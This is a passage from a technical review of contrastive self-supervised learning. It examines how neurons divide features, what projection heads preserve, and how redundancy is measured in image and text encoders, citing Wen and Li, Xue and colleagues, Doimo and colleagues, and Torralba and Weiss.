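To illustrate the acceleration phase, suppose $F_2$ has size $r_1 = 10$ in samples with the strong feature and $r_2 = 0.1$ in samples with the weak one. Leaving out noise and a constant factor, rescaling turns these into $r_1/\sqrt{r_1^2+r_2^2}$ and $r_2/\sqrt{r_1^2+r_2^2}$. Increasing $r_1$ by a small amount hardly changes the rescaled strong response, because the denominator grows almost as fast. Increasing $r_2$ by the same amount changes the rescaled weak response 10,000 times as much. In the full gradient, this greater sensitivity outweighs the strong feature's greater size.

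Holding the other view's output constant is also essential. That output contains only what Neuron 2 has learned on its own, so training doesn't pull Neuron 2 towards the borrowed strong feature. Wen and Li say that if either the rescaling or the constant output is missing, the acceleration doesn't happen and every neuron learns the strong feature.

The proof of the successful outcome covers only two neurons, so it doesn't show how a larger network would divide two features among its neurons. Experiments on three image collections partly support the mechanism. Heads that started with no borrowing worked about as well as standard ones, and the borrowing weights rose and then fell during training, though not always to zero.

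*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) proves that a collapsed network with a linear head cannot escape by small steps, whereas a curved head can push it out. This does not contradict Wen and Li's account, even though their head is linear, because their network starts from random weights and never collapses.

A prediction head doesn't prevent easier features from suppressing harder ones. In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues added random bits to the training images of BYOL, which uses a prediction head and no negatives, and found that feature suppression also occurred there.

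### Features that only the last layer loses

A feature can be missing from the final outputs and still have neurons in an earlier layer. Many contrastive networks end in a projection head, a small set of layers discarded after training. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the layer before the head often works better.

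In a linear network with one layer before a one-layer head, training makes the two layers scale each feature by the same factor. A feature's weight after the head is therefore the square of its weight before the head. If one feature has a hundredth of another's weight after the head, it has a tenth of the other's weight before it. The head makes weak features weaker relative to strong ones, but it can't remove a feature that the earlier layer still represents, because both layers have the same features.

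In a network with thresholds, a feature can disappear after the projection head but remain before it. Xue and colleagues analyse a feature that the augmentation completely randomises, making it useless for matching pairs. Under certain conditions on the starting weights, the feature's weight after the head falls to zero, but its weight before the head stays above a fixed positive level. This is likely because the training signal reaches the earlier layer only through the head. As the head stops responding to the feature, that signal fades to zero and the earlier weight stops changing.

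Weight decay would eventually remove the feature from the earlier layer too. Xue and colleagues estimate that with typical settings, it shrinks an unused weight by only 0.01% over 100 passes through the data. They count one reduction per pass, but weight decay normally acts at every step. With 300 steps per pass and a learning rate of 1, the weight would shrink by about 3%, which is still small. In their experiments, strong weight decay did remove the benefit of reading the earlier layer.

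The same mechanism can preserve subclasses. On CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels, supervised contrastive training gave similar accuracy on the broad classes before and after the head (55.2% and 53.6%). On the 100 finer classes, accuracy fell from 36.0% before the head to 25.7% after it. Many of the subclass features that seemed to have collapsed were therefore still readable before the head.

Xue and colleagues also replaced the trained head with a fixed one that divides each successive output by a larger number. Digit accuracy on photographs with digits pasted onto them was 77.0% with no head and 97.3% with either head. On the finer CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy was 21.8% with no head, 30.2% with the fixed head and 36.0% with the trained head. Unequal scaling therefore accounts for much of the trained head's benefit, but not always all of it.

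*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also finds that outputs lose the most dimensions in the layer the contrastive loss acts on directly. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) argues that a good projection head should filter out information the contrastive task doesn't need.

A projection head can preserve only what the earlier layer has learned. When Chen and colleagues pasted digits onto ImageNet photographs, increasing the number of different digits improved digit recognition and sharply reduced object recognition. Changing the number of layers in the head barely affected this trade-off.

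## Do trained networks outside the theory show the same pattern?

Image networks with wide final layers often carry the same information several times over. But the clearest measurements come from networks trained on labels. They show that random groups of neurons can replace one another, which can happen even if no two neurons share a feature. None of the studies of contrastively trained networks below counts the neurons that hold each feature.

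A direct test would need data whose features are known, as they are in Liao and colleagues' artificial data but not in photographs. It would also need every neuron's correlation with every feature before and after training, measured over many runs from different random starts. These measurements would show whether the neurons that start with the strongest correlations with a feature end up with it, and how often only one of them does.

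Artificial images partly avoid this problem. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) uses 500 pictures of simple objects in five shapes and six colours to find selective neurons in CLIP's image encoder. The experimenters know every shape and colour, but CLIP learned from other images, so its neurons may respond to different categories. Ranking neurons by selectivity also identifies those that respond most exclusively to one category, but doesn't show how many neurons respond to the same feature, such as "red".

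### How indirect methods create and hide duplicates

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the neurons' outputs. If it works equally well on a random half of the neurons, the property must be readable from more than one group of neurons. But this can happen without duplicates. Suppose four neurons output $z_1+z_2$, $z_1-z_2$, $z_1+2z_2$ and $2z_1-z_2$. Any two of them are enough to recover both features exactly, although every neuron mixes the two features and no two neurons are copies. A probe can also miss duplicates. If it reads only the best neuron for each property, it gets the same score whether that neuron has ten copies or none.

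Another method measures how closely two neurons' outputs rise and fall together. Without noise, two pure neurons for the same feature have an activation correlation of 1 or $-1$. Two mixed neurons with outputs $6z_1+8z_2$ and $8z_1+6z_2$ reach 0.96, so they look almost like copies of one pure neuron. Pure neurons for different features can also look like copies if the features usually appear together, as beaks and feathers do. Noise can make real copies look less alike. If half the variance of a weak copy's output is noise, its correlation with a noiseless strong copy is only 0.71.

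Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, or atoms, from a large learned dictionary. If five neurons hold Feature 7, their outputs move together along a single direction, so one atom can describe all five. In that case, counting atoms doesn't reveal the duplicate neurons.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives examples from language models. A transcoder is a similar tool that predicts a layer's output from its input. In some cases, one transcoder feature replaced several active neurons, and its weights were close to a combination of theirs. In another case, two transcoder features split the activity of a single neuron. A concept can therefore have fewer or more dictionary features than neurons.

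### Wen and Li's image experiments

Wen and Li trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations. Without augmentation, the upper layers of a Wide-ResNet, a deep image network with extra-wide layers, learned features that Wen and Li describe as meaningless. Cropping and resizing produced some meaningful features but left dense mixtures of colours. Adding colour distortion removed some of these mixtures and made the edges and shapes clearer. On two-dimensional maps of the outputs, images formed separable clusters only when the augmentation was strong enough.

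They also measured how sparsely neurons fired in the second to fifth layers of AlexNet. Adding colour distortion made the firing sparser in contrastive training. In supervised training, the firing was sparse with any of the augmentations.

These results support the claim that augmentation determines which features a network learns, but they don't show how many neurons learn each feature. If five neurons respond to the same rare pattern, each fires as rarely as a single neuron would.

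Wen and Li also compared supervised and contrastive networks and found similar shapes in both, but more colour in the supervised ones. They used colour distortion only for the contrastive network, so this difference may come from the augmentation alone, not the labels.

### Groups of neurons that can replace one another

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues measured redundancy in networks trained on labels. They kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer, silenced the others, and tested the network without retraining it. They repeated this for 500 random groups of each size.

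Above a critical size, a group still classified almost all the training images correctly, and a linear map from its outputs reproduced the whole layer almost perfectly. Doimo and colleagues call such a group a clone. The table also gives the layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe its outputs.

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Critical group size | Intrinsic dimension |
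|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | About 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | About 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | About 200 | 14 |

The small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. Beyond the critical size, the extra test error fell with the inverse square root of the group's size, as the error of an average does with more independent measurements. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents these experiments again with the same interpretation.

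Clones are hard to reconcile with features held by a single neuron. If only one neuron out of 512 held a feature, a random group of 100 would miss it about 80% of the time. If five neurons held it, the group would miss all of them 34% of the time, and if twenty did, about 1%. But clones don't require twenty pure neurons per feature, because a hundred different mixtures of 12 underlying quantities could also reproduce the whole layer.

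Clones appeared only when training used weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on the training images. On ImageNet, a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer still got about 8% of the training images wrong. It had no clones, and even 4,096 of its neurons couldn't reproduce the others. In Wen and Li's model, by contrast, neurons can share a feature with or without weight decay. Weight decay may help produce clones by removing what is left of each neuron's random starting weights, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

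Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, also chose neurons at random, but trained a new linear classifier on each selection. They studied 30 image networks, none of them trained contrastively. A classifier using a random 20% of the last-layer neurons of ResNet50, a standard image network, came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

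Redundancy depended heavily on the task. While keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy, ResNet50 could lose 90% of the layer's 2,048 neurons on CIFAR-10, 50% on CIFAR-100, and only 20% on a set of flower photographs. Each feature needed to tell flowers apart may therefore have far fewer neurons than each feature needed for CIFAR-10. Redundancy also fell as the layer became narrower. When the last layer had only eight neurons, the classifier needed more than 90% of them.

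For ResNet50, once $k$ exceeded about 20% of the layer's neurons, $k$ random neurons performed about as well as the top $k$ principal components. This suggests that the neurons share most of the layer's main directions of variation, which could be true of either mixed neurons or copies. A training penalty on correlated outputs hardly changed the redundancy. If the redundancy came mainly from copies, the penalty should have reduced it, unless the penalty was too weak. But random neurons performed better than the same number of random mixtures of all the neurons, so the neurons probably aren't arbitrary mixtures.

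Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compared individual neurons using the images that activated each one most strongly. They cropped these images to the relevant part where their method allowed it, then averaged a second network's outputs for them. Neurons with similar averages respond to similar things. In networks trained on ImageNet labels, wider layers were more redundant, and an ℓ1 penalty on the neurons' activity reduced redundancy. This fits the earlier argument that an ℓ1 penalty discourages neurons from sharing a feature.

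Dropout, which turns off random neurons during training, increased redundancy in one network but had little effect in two others. The increase makes sense if copies protect a network against losing a neuron. The method can count related features as duplicates, because a neuron for dogs' ears and one for dogs' fur may both respond most strongly to pictures of dogs.

### Duplicates in contrastively trained encoders

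Contrastively trained networks can be redundant too. When Wang and colleagues randomly removed most of an ordinary contrastive network's outputs, its performance fell only slightly.

Contrastive text encoders vary widely in redundancy. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that cutting the output to 128 numbers lowered performance by about 0.8 points for the encoder gte-Qwen2 and about 13 points for another, E5-large. Yet gte-Qwen2 kept a smaller share of its output, 3.6% compared with 12.5% for E5-large. So contrastive training doesn't by itself determine how redundant an encoder becomes.

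*Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) identifies directions in the outputs of CLIP and similar models that one can remove without affecting image classification. Removing the same number of random directions usually lowered accuracy. Neurons that are copies of each other would create removable directions, because the difference between their outputs is always zero. But directions that contain only noise could also arise without copies.

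Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, looked for duplicate atoms in dictionaries trained on activity from several networks. These included CLIP and DINOv2, an image network trained without labels or contrastive negatives. The largest dictionaries had 12,288 atoms for 768 activity values. For CLIP, the number of duplicates depended almost entirely on the method used to build the dictionary:

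| Method | Duplicate atoms |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 9,270 |
| With coefficients refitted after choosing the atoms | 5,564 |
| With a penalty on similar atoms active together | 56 |
| With both | 1 |

Every row used the same CLIP model, so most of the 9,270 duplicates came from the method. CLIP may still have duplicate neurons even though the last row has only one duplicate, because the penalty removes similar atoms and one atom can represent several neurons.

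Choi and colleagues also tested their methods on artificial data with known features. With 3,072 equally common features, the atoms learned by a widely used type of sparse autoencoder had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true features. With about 9,000 features, the average fell to 0.23. Their full method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, including some with very unequal feature frequencies. That makes it a better tool for finding features, though its runs on real networks agreed with each other less.

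The number of duplicates also depends on what we treat as one feature. A small dictionary for CLIP had one atom for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six, for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. These six had cosines of about 0.5 with one another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts two atoms as redundant if their cosine is at least 0.7, so by that standard the six aren't duplicates. But if we treat "golden retriever" as a single feature, six atoms share it.

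*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also shows that apparent redundancy depends on the method. The 25 most active concepts for an image class fell into a median of 16 groups of related words. Without the method's calibration step, the median was 9, so the decomposition looked much more redundant.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, retrained sparse autoencoders from different random starts. Some atoms reappeared in most runs, and those that didn't still reflected low-dimensional structure that did. In their artificial data, an autoencoder could find the space that a group of features occupied without finding the individual features. Contrastive losses that depend only on inner products have the same ambiguity. These studies retrained the dictionary but not the network it described, so they can't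 show whether a different neuron would capture a feature if the network were trained from a different random start.

### Sinusoids instead of sparse features

In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) explain contrastive learning without relying on sparse features. They assume only that an image collection has the same statistics at every position. For a range of simple augmentations, they prove that a small network can reach the lowest loss with first-layer neurons whose weights are sinusoids, or regular waves of light and dark. Each neuron, or filter, applies the same weights at every position. The network squares the filter outputs, averages them over the image and combines the averages in a linear output layer.

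The theory uses a contrastive loss that matches InfoNCE when the outputs are Gaussian and the batch is very large. Torralba and Weiss trained networks with 256 filters and 32 outputs on six collections of artificial images and three of photographs. The filters became sinusoids on every collection when the two views were crops of the same size. Training with InfoNCE on CIFAR-10 also produced sinusoids.

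These features are dense, since the coefficient of each frequency is approximately Gaussian across a large collection of images and nearly every image contains some of it. In the earlier example with 1,000 sparse features, by contrast, each feature is absent from 99.8% of samples. Nearly every filter trained on ImageNet crops converged to a single frequency, so a neuron can become pure even when its feature is not sparse.

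This is consistent with Wen and Li's theorem about dense noise, because both results depend on which information the two views share. Their masks make the noise in the two views independent, so the network can't use it to match the views. Shifting a crop leaves the strength of each frequency almost unchanged, so the network can use that strength even though it is dense. But Wen and Li's account of how leads widen relies on thresholds that a neuron crosses mainly when its feature is present. Such thresholds don't separate presence from absence when the feature is almost always there.

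The network's output also leaves open how many filters share a frequency. With squared filter responses, output $i$ is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c w_{ic}\sum_k s_{ck}^2\,P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the image's power at frequency $k$, $s_{ck}$ is the strength of filter $c$ at that frequency, $w_{ic}$ is a weight in the output layer, and $N$ is the number of frequencies. If the output weights are equal, one filter with strength 2 at a frequency has the same effect as four filters with strength 1, because $2^2 = 4 \times 1^2$. This is the same tie as in Wen and Li's feature strength. Torralba and Weiss display all 256 filters for several networks but don't count how many share a frequency.

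They prove that each frequency gets its own filter in one special case, when the network has as many filters as outputs and its output layer is fixed as a random orthogonal matrix. At the lowest loss, the matrix of squared filter strengths then has orthogonal rows. Because squares can't be negative, two orthogonal rows can't both have a positive entry for the same frequency, so no two filters can share a frequency. With no spare filters, each must carry exactly one. The experiments with 256 filters and 32 outputs don't meet these conditions.

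On CIFAR-10, longer training also led the filters to learn higher frequencies and lowered the loss, but recognition accuracy peaked after about 100 passes through the data.

Stronger augmentations, close to those in current systems, produced localized filters instead of sinusoids. A localized pattern such as an edge can be absent from most places in an image, which is closer to Wen and Li's account. However, Torralba and Weiss didn't measure how sparsely these filters respond. The theory covers small networks that are far less accurate than leading systems. A deeper network could build sparse features in later layers from dense ones in the first, so the two accounts may hold in different layers.

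### Where the assumptions matter

Wen and Li train only one layer, so a feature is a fixed direction in that layer's input. In a deep network, earlier layers change during training, and the same feature may move to a different direction in a later layer's input. A neuron that starts out strongly correlated with the feature could then lose its advantage before it has grown much. The claim that the starting weights determine a feature's candidate neurons therefore depends on training only one layer. Wen and Li call studying deeper networks an important open direction.

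They also assume that the features are orthogonal. The guarantee of pure neurons depends on this assumption, which lets a neuron grow along one feature without gaining any correlation with the others. A layer with 768 neurons can represent at most 768 orthogonal directions, so the 12,288 atoms in the largest dictionaries for CLIP can't all be orthogonal. If two features have a cosine of 0.5, like the retriever atoms, a neuron aligned with one has a correlation of half its weight length with the other. With 1,000 features, the threshold at the start of stage II is 0.12 times that length, so the neuron would respond to both.

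Full coverage depends on the features occurring independently, because a network may never need a feature that always accompanies an easier one.

The hand-set thresholds widen the leads in stage II. Without them, all candidates would keep growing at the same rate, and the mixtures in the starting weights would largely remain. Several neurons would still carry each feature, so the thresholds affect purity and concentration but not whether duplicates exist. Dreyer and colleagues also point out that transformer-based image networks often lack ReLUs, which makes it easier for a neuron to mix features.

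Most working systems rescale their outputs to length one, which removes the fixed budget for each feature. Suppose one sample contains only Feature 1 and another contains Features 1 and 2 with the same sign for Feature 1. For pure neurons with negligible thresholds, their similarity after rescaling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}}$$

The similarity is 0.71 if the features are equally strong and 0.89 if Feature 1 is four times as strong. Doubling both strengths doesn't change the similarity, so growth can't stop just because $F_1$ reaches a particular value. The features now compete for a share of the output's length. But different ways of dividing a feature among neurons are still tied, because the similarity still depends only on each feature's total strength.

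Finally, the separate stages, and the final shares that follow from them, depend on very small starting weights. Standard starting weights are usually large enough that the outputs differ noticeably from the first step, so the negatives could interfere while the leads are still widening.
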